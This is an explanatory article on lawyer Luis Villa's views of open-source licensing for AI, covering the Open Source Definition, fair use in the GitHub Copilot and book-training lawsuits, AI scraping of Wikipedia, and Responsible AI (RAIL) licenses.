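# Luis Villa on open-source AI licensing and the Open Source AI Definition

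## Who is Luis Villa, and what does he mean by "open(ish)"?

Luis Villa is an American lawyer and former programmer who specializes in open source software, meaning software whose license lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. He has written and spoken for years about how far that idea applies to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies and research groups publish AI models under many different terms, and many of them call the result "open". Villa uses the word "open(ish)" for judging openness by degree and by several values, whereas the older definitions are based only on license terms.

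### Career

Villa studied computer science at Duke University and then worked on GNOME, a free desktop for Linux computers, at Ximian, a startup that Novell bought in 2003. He worked in quality assurance, and the early talks he lists in *Presentations* are largely about how GNOME handled bug reports and why a project should want a "bugmaster". He also sat on GNOME's board and maintained an operating system for Lego robots, according to his short profile, *Luis Villa*.

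He graduated from Columbia Law School in 2009. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, he led the drafting of version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License (MPL), and he kept working on it after moving to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in 2011. Mozilla published the license in January 2012. He also advised Google at the firm in the litigation over Android, according to UC Law SF's *Luis Villa*. Oracle had sued Google for copying parts of the Java programming interface, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court held that the copying was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright holder's consent.

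Villa then joined the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as deputy general counsel and later became its head of community engagement. From 2012 to 2015 he sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that approves open source licenses, and he chaired its licensing committee. In 2017 he was practicing law on his own, according to Stanford Law School's *14th Annual Stanford E-Commerce Best Practices Conference*. He then became general counsel of Tidelift, a company he co-founded to support open source maintainers and the businesses that depend on their packages.

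Creative Commons (2023), the nonprofit behind the standard licenses for sharing text and images, announced Villa's appointment to its board on July 5, 2023. Fischer's *Tidelift joins Sonar* (2024) announced on December 17, 2024 that Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, had agreed to buy Tidelift. Villa is now VP Legal for Product and Policy at SonarSource (Sonar's formal name) and an adjunct professor at UC Law SF. He also counsels Sonar's AI team, according to LexLab's *Luis Villa*.

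Villa has drafted licenses, judged other people's, and advised a company that had copied code without a license, so his complaints about licensing come from experience.

### What an open source license does

Copyright covers a program from the moment someone writes it, and by default nobody else may copy, change or distribute it. A license is the owner's permission to do those things, usually on conditions. At a panel that OSI held in October 2022 and published as *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that a license gives users certainty, because those who follow its terms know that the owner has no claim against them. Walsh added that where copyright law already allows an act, as with fair use, nobody needs the license and its conditions don't apply.

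There are two main kinds of open source license. A permissive license, such as the MIT or Apache license, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, so a company may build the code into a closed product. A copyleft license, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share it on the same terms. Villa's MPL 2.0 falls in between because its copyleft applies to individual files. A developer who distributes changed MPL files must share them, but may combine them with other files under any license.

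OSI decides what counts as open source by the ten criteria for licenses in its Open Source Definition (OSD). A license must allow free redistribution and modified versions. The program must come with source code, in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes. The license may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of use, so it cannot rule out business use or genetic research. At the 2022 panel, Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, traced this rule to "freedom zero", the free software movement's name for the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Maffulli said the movement's early members knew that their code could end up in a weapon, but still judged that restrictions would slow computer science for very little gain.

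### Why an AI model fits the definition badly

The OSD assumes there is one main thing to license. A programmer writes source code, a compiler turns it into a binary the machine can run, and anyone with the source can change it and recompile.

Machine learning has more parts. Villa (2017), in *Machine Learning for Open Lawyers*, took an audience of open source attorneys through them one at a time. Developers first gather data, which can mean millions of videos. They extract "features", the aspects of the data that matter for the task, such as the edges of a building in a photograph. They label the right answers. Then they build a network of simple functions called neurons. A typical neuron takes inputs x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

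output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In Villa's example, a network for reading handwritten digits takes in 784 values, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights start out random. Training consists of running examples through the network, comparing its output with the labels, and adjusting the weights until the output is right. The result is a very large array of numbers.

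Five years later, in *Open(ish) ML* (2022), a set of slides for a meeting of Linux Foundation lawyers, Villa sorted all this into three things that someone might license: data, code and model. He proposed replacing "is it open" with "is what open?" A developer can release the training code but withhold the data, or publish only the weights.

The OSD's rule that source code must be the preferred form for modification also fits AI models poorly. Villa noted that a model is not that form, and left open what follows from that. The data and training code are closer to source, but rebuilding a model from them can cost far more than recompiling a program. Villa told the lawyers that "training is definitely not compiling". People can also change a model by adjusting the finished weights, which Villa saw was getting easier.

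Another difference is that a software project can begin as a few hundred lines of code and gain contributors as it becomes useful, while a model needs large amounts of data all at once. Villa put the biggest open(ish) image collection of 2022 at 240 terabytes and remarked that people in the field consider Wikipedia a small data set.

Open source licenses work in most of the world because nearly every country has joined the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that Villa likes to describe to programmers as a platform on which national laws build. Rights in data have no such common base. On the OSI panel he named the United States, the EU, Japan and Mexico as places with different rules, and admitted that he had no good idea how a global community could write one license that works in all of them. In 2017 he also asked whether model weights, as an array that no human can comprehend, are protectable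 at all. If they are not, the licensor has no copyright to enforce. He thought it highly probable that legislatures would write special laws for this material, as the EU had done for databases, and that existing licenses might become obsolete.

### The founding essay

Villa set out his response in "why open(ish)", the essay behind his newsletter on machine learning and openness. He was publishing the newsletter by November 2022, when his slides sent the audience there for more, "weekly(ish)", and he revised the essay in January 2023. Silicon Flatirons' *Luis Villa* still describes him as the newsletter's writer when he was on the Creative Commons board, which was July 2023 at the earliest. The newsletter's about page gives his SonarSource title, so it was edited at the end of 2024 or later, but that doesn't show whether he still sends out issues.

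Villa explains the name on the site's about page, *What is this site?*. He writes that people who practice openness have always known that it involves many things, but the formal definitions "have over-focused on intellectual property licensing". He wants to bring in community, governance, ethics, business and the wider culture. He counts himself among those responsible for the focus on licensing. He told the OSI panel that lawyers like him had long taught programmers to use a copyright license whenever they wanted to control how others used their work, and that this habit was now reaching its limits.

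In the essay's opening paragraphs, which an education forum reprinted in *Tagged Cooltech*, Villa calls "open" a shortcut for a shifting mix of values, rules and techniques. The word is useful when it lets people with slightly different aims get on with the work, but it does harm when nearly identical definitions conflict and people get angry.

He expects machine learning to bring a "third(ish) wave" of openness. In his telling, free tools that were better than their proprietary rivals shaped the first wave, and the move to cloud computing shaped the second, undermining what the movement had believed about how software empowers people. He gives several reasons for expecting a third:

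- Machine learning makes it easier to create things, where the web mostly made it easier to consume and share them. That changes the role of software in society.
- Many AI practitioners put ethics first and reject the freedom to run a program for racist or sexist ends. Defenders of freedom zero will at least need strong counter-arguments.
- Regulators are paying machine learning more attention than any earlier kind of software, so "we don't need to respond at all" has stopped being a credible position.
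- AI tools will change how people collaborate, and with that the economics and culture of open projects.

Villa thought newcomers would redefine "open" during this wave, and he did not want to "waste my short life arguing over rigid rules". He would try not to act as a gatekeeper in the newsletter. He was blunter in his 2022 slides, where he answered the question of whether any of this is "open" with "I don't care". His reasons included the speed of change and his own tiredness.

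### The values

In place of a test, Villa offers a list of what he looks at. Four items are values proper.

*Easy entry* means that interested people can "just show up" and contribute something meaningful. Legal permission is only part of this, because someone who is allowed to retrain a model but can't afford the computing power can't really take part. Villa writes that he gave machine learning little attention, despite the 2017 talk, because the cost of training and data had long looked insurmountable. By late 2022 he saw these barriers falling, though unevenly.

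*Governance* requires that people outside the core group have some say. The minimum is the right to fork, meaning to copy the project and develop it separately. A project may go further, through technology, custom or law. Every open source license grants the right to fork, so ordinary open source software meets the minimum. Models are a harder case because a group that forks the weights but lacks the data or money to retrain is in a weak position against the original developer.

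*Legibility* is how well outsiders can understand the software, and for Villa those outsiders include governments and the people the software affects. He prefers the word to "transparency" because he thinks people confuse three questions: whether a thing is available to read, whether anyone can read it, and whether anyone does. A developer can publish all of a model's weights without helping the public understand why it produces a given output. At the OSI panel, Villa praised a demonstration of an image generator that marked which parts of a picture the system associated with "bald", "angry" and "research". Such a tool adds legibility without releasing anything more. He did not think the problem was unique to AI, and mentioned Toyota's braking software, a trade secret that only certain expert witnesses saw and that, by his account, horrified them.

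A 2016 talk by Villa is a likely precursor to this way of thinking. In it, he interpreted the free software movement's four freedoms through the "capability approach" of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which measures freedom by what people are actually able to do, not just by what the rules allow. Easy entry and legibility both apply that measure to software, though Villa does not make the connection in the essay.

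Of his values, Villa holds *ethical outcomes* most tentatively. He cares about the morality of software, but finds it plausible that corporate openness does more good than harm, even though it sometimes helps bad actors. He is therefore willing to consider licenses that ban harmful uses, which the Open Source Definition excludes, but he doesn't assume the worst about models released without restrictions.

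He is less attached to techniques than to these values. He wants real collaboration among peers, and finds a project run entirely inside one organization "fairly uninteresting" whatever its license. He considers the ability to repair and improve software a nice-to-have for now, because modern code is already too complex for most people to fix and machine learning is likely to be worse. He also thinks communities need ways to pass on and enforce their norms, and says outright that the older movement was wrong to fixate on licenses. He enjoys open projects for being humane, radical, fundamental and optimistic, but attaches a caution to each quality. For example, fundamental projects, which everything else builds on, have to provide for their maintainers.

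Villa added the topic of power last, after a friend discussing the essay with him asked how machine learning affects power in the industry. He realized that his draft never used the word, although he had been asking the question for at least fifteen years. He writes that many people joined the movement because it challenged the dominant firms, and were surprised when it often strengthened them. He now believes that no discussion of openness is complete without considering power.

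### Who polices the word?

One objection is that companies can easily abuse a word that has no fixed test. They gain goodwill by calling a product open, and some do so without granting the freedoms the word implies. It's FOSS reports that OSI criticized Meta for marketing its Llama models as open source when they were open weight at best. Mark Collier, chief operating officer of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, supports OSI's separate definition for AI because he thinks clear standards can prevent such misuse.

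Villa does not address this objection directly, but the essay contains parts of an answer. In the slides, he says the word never had a uniform meaning, since it covered both copyleft and permissive licensing, and both corporate and individual projects. His list can also be stricter than a license check. Suppose a company trains a model in private, publishes the weights under the Apache license, and takes no outside contributions. OSI has approved that license, but by Villa's values the release does poorly on governance and collaboration, and the question about power would draw attention to what the company gets out of it.

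This works for a reader who has the time and knowledge to go through the list, but a marketing department can pick the value on which its product does best and plausibly call the product open(ish). Villa does not rank the values, say how much of each is enough, or name anyone to judge. These omissions matter more once the word has legal consequences. At the same 2022 panel, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, described how EU legislators were debating exemptions for open source models in the AI Act. An official who applies such an exemption has to decide yes or no, and a list of values is not enough for that. Villa has also worked on formal rules himself, drafting a rewrite of the OSD.

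## May AI developers train on open code and on Wikipedia?

If copyright law already lets a company train a model on published code or encyclopedia articles, the company can ignore the license conditions their authors chose, including copyleft and attribution. Villa took up this question in 2021, when GitHub was testing Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts more open source projects than any other site, and Copilot's model was trained on the public code there.

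Villa gave his analysis in *We ask a lawyer about GitHub Copilot*, an episode of the JavaScript podcast JS Party. He saw several reasons why people were angry about Copilot. Companies feared that its suggestions would put someone else's code into their products. Many authors felt that the code was theirs. Those who used copyleft licenses had shared their work on the understanding that others would share in return.

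Villa also disclosed that he got his invitation to the closed test through his connection to Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, who had co-founded Villa's old employer Ximian. He said the two hadn't discussed Copilot much. He added that he was no apologist for Microsoft, having got into open source partly because he was convinced the company was evil.

### Two possible infringers

Villa considers whether GitHub infringes copyright separately from whether a programmer who accepts a Copilot suggestion does. GitHub needs a defense such as fair use because building a training set requires downloading copies of whole projects. The programmer copies, at most, the code that Copilot suggests. A court could therefore find that GitHub infringed but its customers did not, though Villa tends to think that neither did.

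American judges invented fair use, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976 (Villa said the 1950s). Section 107 of the act tells courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part is in relation to the whole
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

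Villa recited these from memory and left out the second.

To judge the purpose of a use, courts since the 1990s have asked whether it is "transformative", a word that does not appear in the statute. Villa's main precedent is Google Book Search, for which Google scanned millions of books without asking and showed searchers short extracts. Authors sued, and the courts held that the scanning was fair use. Villa reasoned that programmers who shared code were not in the business of building Copilot, just as publishers had not been in the business of building such a search engine. GitHub's commercial motive counts against it, but Google had one too. A programmer who accepts a sorting function from Copilot and uses it to sort things has a weaker argument, because that use transforms nothing. The programmer's defense has to rest on the other fair use factors.

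The factor that Villa forgot probably helps both parties a little. Copyright protects functional works such as software less strongly than novels. In Oracle's case against Google, the Supreme Court counted this factor in Google's favor because Google had copied only declarations, the lines that name functions and specify how to call them. Copilot's training data also contained the code that implements functions, which gets more protection.

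GitHub and Copilot's users differ most in how much they copy. GitHub copied everything, as Google had done with the books. A programmer might end up with five of the Linux kernel's millions of lines, and Villa thought a judge would "laugh that out of court". But he said that copying a small part isn't always fair use. A magazine once obtained an advance copy of President Gerald Ford's memoir and printed the part about pardoning Richard Nixon. Although this was only a small share of the book, the Supreme Court rejected fair use because it was the part people would buy the book for. By the same reasoning, Villa warned against using Copilot to imitate a competitor's programming interface or to write an MIT-licensed substitute for a GPL library, because the suggestions would probably resemble the original.

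He also cited GitHub's internal testing, in which about 0.1% of suggestions appeared to match existing code. At that rate, a programmer who sees 50 suggestions a day would see a match about once every 20 working days. The risk also varies, since someone rebuilding a well-known library should expect more matches than average.

The last consideration is the effect on the market. Nobody was trying to license five lines of code, and the programmer would otherwise have written them. Villa admitted that GitHub's position was worse than Google's. Book Search helped publishers by showing a limited extract next to a link for buying the book, whereas Copilot sends nothing back to the author. Even so, he found it very hard to imagine a court deciding that this was not fair use.

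### Fair use for Oracle's code and for copyleft code

Villa was frustrated with programmers who had cheered Google for copying Oracle's interface but objected when GitHub copied their code. Courts treat both the GPL and Oracle's terms as copyright licenses, so judges can't rule one way for Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, and another way for Oracle's Larry Ellison. Villa pointed out that many copyleft licenses, including some he worked on, have clauses confirming that they do not limit fair use. These clauses have no legal effect, since the law already guarantees fair use, but the drafters included them because they thought it mattered ethically.

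This argument works against anyone who supports fair use only when it's convenient. But a programmer could consistently accept Google's copying and oppose GitHub's because, as Villa himself noted, Google copied the declarations and carefully rewrote the rest, while GitHub copied whole projects.

Villa also argued that weaker fair use could bias face recognition by restricting developers to licensed pictures. Developers need pictures of people of different races and genders, and he said no such collection is for sale because stock photo agencies have biases of their own. He conceded that this argument has less to do with code.

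Villa also worried about concentration in the AI industry. EleutherAI, a group that built an open model in the style of OpenAI's GPT, had included open source code in its training data before Copilot appeared. If such training required permission, Villa argued, only organizations with strong legal teams could do it. He admitted that the price of computing power might concentrate the industry anyway. These are reasons for a legislature to protect training, but a judge might give them little weight when applying the four fair use factors to one company.

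Villa still did not approve of how GitHub had behaved. He said on JS Party that one can act legally and still be a jerk. GitHub had said it would try to warn users when a suggestion probably came from existing code, and he welcomed that whether or not the law required it. He thought years of good relations with open source developers had made the company too comfortable to notice how much Copilot would upset people.

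### The plaintiffs' case

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and longtime open source programmer, came to the opposite conclusion. In *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, he described Copilot as mainly an engine for violating open source licenses. As TechnoLlama's *Copilot the next stage in the AI copyright wars* summarizes his argument, Copilot learned from code whose licenses impose conditions, such as copyleft and attribution, that it does not meet. Microsoft therefore needs a fair use defense, but Butterick argues that none covers training and that Microsoft is therefore infringing.

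Villa disagrees with him only on the claim about fair use. He agreed that if Copilot violates the GPL, it also violates the notice requirement in permissive licenses such as MIT and BSD, but he had noticed that JavaScript programmers rarely comply with that requirement and mostly treat code under those licenses as if it were in the public domain. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, Butterick's co-counsel, said in a statement in ADTmag's *Class Action Against GitHub Copilot* (2022) that Microsoft had no right to treat open source code that way.

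The two sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI on November 3, 2022, on behalf of a proposed class of possibly millions of GitHub users. Butterick (2022), in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot*, listed grounds that included violations of the attribution terms of 11 popular licenses, GitHub's own terms of service, and section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1202 forbids removing "copyright management information", such as the author's name or a copyright notice.

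### What the courts have decided

Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. After further rounds of litigation, one DMCA claim and two breach-of-contract claims remained. Tigar then dismissed the DMCA claim, and the programmers appealed that decision.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the programmers on September 16, 2026. Miller (2026), writing for the panel in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, accepted that they could sue because they plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Their complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word. The claim failed on the meaning of "remove or alter". The court held that Copilot creates a new work that never had the notice, rather than taking the notice off an existing copy. The judges declined to consider the programmers'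 other theory, about what went into the model rather than what came out. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that this was because the programmers had not given enough notice that they meant to pursue it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) wrote for the group that the plaintiffs had tried to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. In *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) called the decision the first major appellate ruling on how AI coding tools can use open source code.

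GitHub's win fits Villa's forecast but does not test it, because the court interpreted a rule about notices and did not rule on fair use. The appeal did not include the contract claims. Villa's analysis leaves open the question they raise of whether a developer with a fair use defense can still have obligations under a contract.

Lawsuits over books are a better test. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on fair use within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training a language model on books was highly transformative and fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood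 the market with works that compete with the originals. In 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal and cited the divergent rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

Chhabria's reasoning is a problem for Villa's argument on the fourth fair use factor. Villa asked whether anyone was trying to sell the particular lines that Copilot suggested, while Chhabria considered how all of a model's output affects the people whose work went into it. Programmers could make Chhabria's argument more easily now than in 2021. Miller describes OpenAI's Codex as a tool that drafts code autonomously. A company might have such a tool write a replacement for an open source library, and it could not then argue that the tool had supplied only five lines.

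The third ruling went against the developer. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighboring states, held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defense for training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. Villa had said in 2021 that a teacher gets more latitude than a rival publisher. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect other courts to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

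Trial court rulings have so far largely supported Villa's prediction, but its hardest test will come on appeal. He had become more cautious before any of these rulings. In *Open Source is Critical Infrastructure*, an Intel podcast from around mid-2024, he said the letter of the law had not changed and the Google Books decision still gave the answer under American law. But he added that judges are "word nerds" who understood and liked book search, whereas with AI "the vibes are bad" and comprehension is poor. He tells developers that nobody knows which analogy a court will adopt, and that the choice will make a huge difference. The California rulings support his point, since Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write and Chhabria rejected the comparison.

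### Europe's opt-out

Villa limited his forecast to the United States and said he wanted to hear more from European and Japanese lawyers. The European Union has no general fair use doctrine, but its 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large amounts of material. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For material on the public web, the reservation can be machine-readable. Research organizations have a separate exception, which rights holders cannot opt out of.

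On JS Party, Villa summed this up as a system where authors can keep their work out of machine learning if they explicitly say so. One of the hosts wondered whether code repositories would soon have their own robots.txt, the file where site owners list what crawlers should not access. Villa replied that a group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, was working on that. An open source developer would have to state the opt-out outside the license, because a license that bans machine learning discriminates against a field of use and fails the OSD.

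### Wikipedia and the price of open access

By 2024 Villa was worried about what website owners would do to protect themselves. He told Intel that the web had been a commons partly through neglect, because nobody saw how to make money from what was on it. He had just co-written a paper that used the Internet Archive to track the terms of service of major sites in AI training sets. Within a year, many of those sites had added terms against scraping, the automated copying of their pages. Reddit changed its robots.txt to let in Google and, by his account, nobody else. Villa understood why Reddit did it but called it a sad moment.

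The Wikimedia Foundation can't close Wikipedia in this way without giving up its purpose, and it doesn't own the text. The Signpost (2025), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, explained that individual editors hold the copyright and publish under a Creative Commons license that already lets anyone reuse their work. The foundation's paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, therefore sells convenient access and advertises "zero licensing fees". The license does require credit, but if training is fair use, that condition doesn't bind a developer who only trains on the articles. The foundation is left to make requests, and in November 2025 it called on AI companies to credit the volunteers and to use Enterprise instead of scraping, Çıtak (2025) reported in *Wikipedia tells AI companies to stop scraping and start paying*.

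Scraping costs Wikimedia money. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, wrote that demand had grown significantly since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million media files on Wikimedia Commons. *Mining the commons* reports that bandwidth for multimedia downloads rose 50% and attributes 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic to bots. Small donations from readers have long paid for the servers, so in effect donors subsidize the training of commercial models. Readership has also declined. According to The Living Library, the foundation found that human page views had fallen 8% in a year, once it had identified bots that were posing as people. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the loss is due to AI. Open Future's *Wikimedia the commons and the new Ai knowledge loop* (2026) contends that AI breaks a two-way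 exchange that had sustained Wikimedia for over two decades.

In his best-known remark on the subject, posted on Mastodon on April 12, 2026, after a day of talking to Wikipedians, Villa said that they experience AI as "an outright high-volume assault". He distinguished this from the milder complaint of people who tried AI in 2024 and thought it was bad, and said that anyone building AI tools for editors had to grapple with it. He did not say what the assault consists of, but machine-written articles are probably part of it, because in November 2025 Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The traffic figures make Villa's account plausible, but they measure the load on servers, and the only evidence in his post about the load on editors is one day of conversations.

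Two months earlier, in a post of February 11, Villa wondered how to protect LWN (a news site about Linux), OpenStreetMap and the Wikimedia Foundation without also blocking "socially-beneficial extraction of data from our data monopolist overlords". He didn't know where to draw the line and said someone needed to think about it "very hard". The difficulty follows from his own position on fair use, because a right to scrape that helps researchers study a dominant platform also lets a large AI company exploit a small nonprofit. A ban would protect both the nonprofit and the platform.

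Part of the problem is easier to solve if the law treats copying and server load separately. Fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, and it does not give anyone the right to send unlimited requests to someone else's servers. The programmer Willison (2025) sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia, since Wikipedia offers its contents as bulk downloads. A rule against overloading sites could therefore stop the worst behavior and still leave the text available to a group like EleutherAI. Such a rule would not bring back readers or secure credit for editors. Platforms could also abuse a broad power over access, as Villa feared when Reddit let in a single search engine.

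Molly White, who writes a technology newsletter, sees a similar danger to the one Villa sees. In *Wait, not like that*, she argues that the real threat is AI companies killing the projects that produce open knowledge, rather than AI using that knowledge. Creative Commons has proposed a voluntary remedy called "CC signals", described in *AI and the Commons* (2025), through which the stewards of large collections can indicate how they want AI developers to give something back. Villa sits on the Creative Commons board, but that is not evidence of what he thinks of the scheme. White considers such signals a good technical foundation on which others could build enforcement, but sees a weakness in relying on the good will of scrapers, some of whom have ignored robots.txt. A signal could have legal force in the EU if it amounts to a reservation of rights. In the United States, copyright law would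 let a developer ignore it if Villa is right about fair use.

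## Can a license keep an AI model from being misused, or does that take regulation?

If training is fair use, authors have little control over what AI developers do with their published work. Developers also have little control over a model once they publish it, because anyone who downloads it can use it to harass or spy on people. By 2022 a group of researchers and lawyers was promoting Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, which permit reuse but ban a list of harmful uses. That autumn Villa analyzed them in *Evaluating the RAIL license family*, an essay now on Sonar's website. He concluded that RAIL was not open source but might still be the most important license of the next three to five years.

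### How a RAIL license works

The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL license as one that bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes the work on to impose at least the same bans. OpenRAIL licenses are otherwise about as permissive as the Apache license, letting anyone use, change and sell the model without paying. Other RAIL licenses allow only research. A letter at the end of the name shows whether the license covers data (D), applications (A), models (M) or source code (S).

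The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* gives the example of a company that adapts a model to run a commercial chatbot. The company may sell the chatbot on its own terms, but those terms must include the original license's bans. The initiative compares this duty to copyleft, but copyleft also makes a company share its improved version, while an OpenRAIL license lets the company keep its version closed.

BigScience, a research collaboration, wrote the first such license for a model in 2022, to cover its language model BLOOM. It then wrote a general version, OpenRAIL-M, which the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted by deleting two of the bans. The bans, which typically include harassment and medical advice, are in an appendix so that each project can choose its own.

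These bans discriminate against fields of use, so the licenses don't meet the Open Source Definition. The RAIL Initiative agrees that they are not open source. Villa still considered them open in some everyday senses, because they encourage collaboration and most people can use and modify the tools.

### Why Villa expected RAIL to spread

In *So you want to write a successful license* (2021), Villa argued that drafting hardly matters to a license's success. Many lawyers considered version 2 of the GPL badly written and possibly unenforceable, yet it was hugely successful, while version 3 and Villa's own MPL 2.0 were better written but spread more slowly. He said a new license needs years of work by a movement, and he advised anyone who hadn't planned one not to write a license.

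In the RAIL essay he checked the new licenses for five signs of success, most of which he had found in the history of open source:

- An application that people can't avoid. Linux and MySQL forced lawyers to come to terms with the GPL, and Villa expected Stable Diffusion and BLOOM to do the same for RAIL.
- Education for lawyers, who can veto a license at their companies. The GPL had a 22,000-word FAQ. The RAIL Initiative had a website and speakers, but it was too early to know whether it would keep this up.
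- Advocates among developers. Stallman promoted the GPL but all but campaigned against the AGPL, a variant for software that runs on servers, and few developers adopted it. In AI, the practitioners themselves were asking for ethical limits.
- Partners. IBM's investment in Linux helped the GPL. RAIL had Hugging Face, which offered it in the menu where developers choose a license for their models.
- Governance, meaning a trusted way to revise the license. RAIL was young, and Villa assumed its leaders were working on this.

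Villa found nearly all the signs good, but his 2022 checklist leaves out a question from his earlier post, which asked how a movement would enforce its license. In that earlier post, he mocked the idea that copyright licensing would stop mass murderers. He suggested choosing a few cautious targets. For example, a climate license might restrict only the 100 companies with the largest carbon reserves. RAIL's bans, by contrast, apply to every user.

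### Villa's objections

In the RAIL essay, Villa returned to his 2017 doubt about whether copyright protects model weights. Developers make some creative choices when they set up training, but he thought the weights were closer to data than to creative expression. If someone accused him of breaking a model's license, his first defense would probably be that he didn't need one. There is still no settled precedent. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers copyright in weights unlikely because the law requires a human author.

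A licensor could rely on contract law instead, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are generally skeptical of terms that a website only links to. The problem is worse for RAIL than for Apache. If nobody owns the weights, people can keep using an Apache-licensed model, but a RAIL licensor may have no way to enforce its bans on certain uses.

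Villa also worried that the license would not bind rich and poor developers equally. In a large copyleft project, many contributors own parts of the code, so nobody can change the license alone. Mozilla needed years to change its license, and most experts think the Linux kernel's developers could never change theirs. This protects small contributors, because even the biggest company has to follow the same terms. But a company with enough money and access to the source code can retrain a model from scratch and release the new version on any terms it likes.

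Developers have changed license terms between releases. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) that Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL license to an open source one and back. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license.

Villa thought the license's most radical clause was the one that required users to make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version of the model. A business that complied would give an outsider control over a running system. If an update blocked a feature the business had added, the license offered no way to settle the conflict. BigScience had meant the clause for dangerous failures, but other developers also objected, and a later version, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped it.

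Developers can in principle combine models whose licenses ban different uses, by obeying both lists of bans. If one license bans medical advice and the other bans police use, the combined model can't be used for either. But the allowed uses shrink with each added list, and someone has to keep track of them. The GPL is harder to reconcile with these bans because it forbids extra restrictions on modified versions.

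McDuff and colleagues ran an online tool that lets developers build a RAIL license from 10 mandatory and 15 optional bans. It produced 308 licenses in 14 months, and half of the users customized the list of bans. They also found that the best-known licenses ban similar things in similar words, which should make combining them easier. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found license conflicts in 52% of the supply chains behind software that uses language models. Much of that had nothing to do with RAIL, because they also counted missing licenses and mismatches between ordinary open source licenses. Their study supports Villa's concern about education more clearly. Questions about what the terms allow made up 21% of the license discussions about models, compared with under 4% for open source software.

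Villa's last major objection was that a one-page list of banned uses can't substitute for criminal and product liability law, which fill hundreds of pages, not counting the court decisions that interpret them. A short list will ban some harmless uses and miss some harmful ones. For example, a developer would have to guess whether a ban on medical advice covers an app that explains the leaflet in a box of pills.

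### The hospital and the harasser

Villa expected a ban on medical advice in a model's license to have some effect, and a ban on harassment to have practically none. A hospital that downloads the model has compliance staff who read the license and want at least to appear to follow it. A serial harasser doesn't read licenses and already ignores laws with harsher penalties, and the model's developer is in a poor position to sue.

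The license therefore mostly restrains users who already answer to regulators. It could even block a hospital's safe use of the model. According to the RAIL Initiative, a user who has fixed the problem behind a ban must ask the licensor for a separate license.

Villa discussed this with Muñoz Ferrandis, who co-wrote the license, at the Open Source Initiative's panel on October 13, 2022. Villa said licenses could restrain governments as well as large companies, because their lawyers read the terms. Muñoz Ferrandis replied that he had never expected full control and that deterring even a small share of misuse was a gain. He also argued that developers treat a license as a social institution and don't care whether copyright supports it. Kat Walsh, general counsel of Creative Commons, had once hoped that copyright licenses could build norms but had become skeptical, because many of the people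 who think about norms have never read the licenses. Creative Commons prefers to publish advice on good conduct separately from its licenses.

Villa suggested treating the two kinds of user differently. For people like the harasser, the authors could let third parties enforce the license, as the Cryptographic Autonomy License does, or accept that criminal law is the better tool. He also suggested requiring users to disclose information instead of banning uses, which would help regulators do their job.

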